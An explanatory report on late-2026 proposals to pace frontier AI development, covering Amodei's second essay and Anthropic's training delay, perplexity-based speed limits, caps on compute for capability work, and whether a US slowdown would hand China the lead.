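Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will make up some of the lost time.

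He also proposed five principles for American law, because he thought voluntary measures could not bind everyone. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

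### What a speed limit would measure

Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree not to pass a set score until they can monitor their models well enough. Such a limit requires a way to measure intelligence, which has no agreed unit. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next fragment a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

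The measure is hard to game with practice questions, but it misses many gains in ability. R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics came from reward training, after the model had learned to predict text, so a limit on perplexity would not have prevented them. Pachocki concedes that reasoning techniques can increase ability without changing the score.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose instead to cap the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check. In their illustration, the capped share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The delay could be longer if computing power is as serious a bottleneck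 as some economists think, or shorter if millions of artificial researchers can make do with few experiments.

### The objection about China

Amodei rejects a complete stop. In the second essay he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei mostly asserts the last of these rather than arguing for it. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, and then an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would favour resuming as slowly as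 possible without losing the race.

The disagreement depends partly on how Chinese companies would respond to an American slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are 6 or 7 months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They train on the outputs of American models, for example, and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, so the pace of American progress affects theirs.

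Limits on computing power may also set a company back less than they seem to. If each step up in ability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, a company that gives up half of its chips loses only about a third of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

This is a fair answer to the claim that any slowdown gives China the lead. It doesn't support a slowdown of many years, like Lifland's, because Chinese companies would still make some progress with nobody ahead of them to copy. ChinaTalk is more confident about a milder policy, in which American companies keep building at full speed but wait longer to release new models, so that Chinese companies have less to learn from. But an intelligence explosion would begin inside a company, with models it had not yet released, so delaying their release would not slow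 it.
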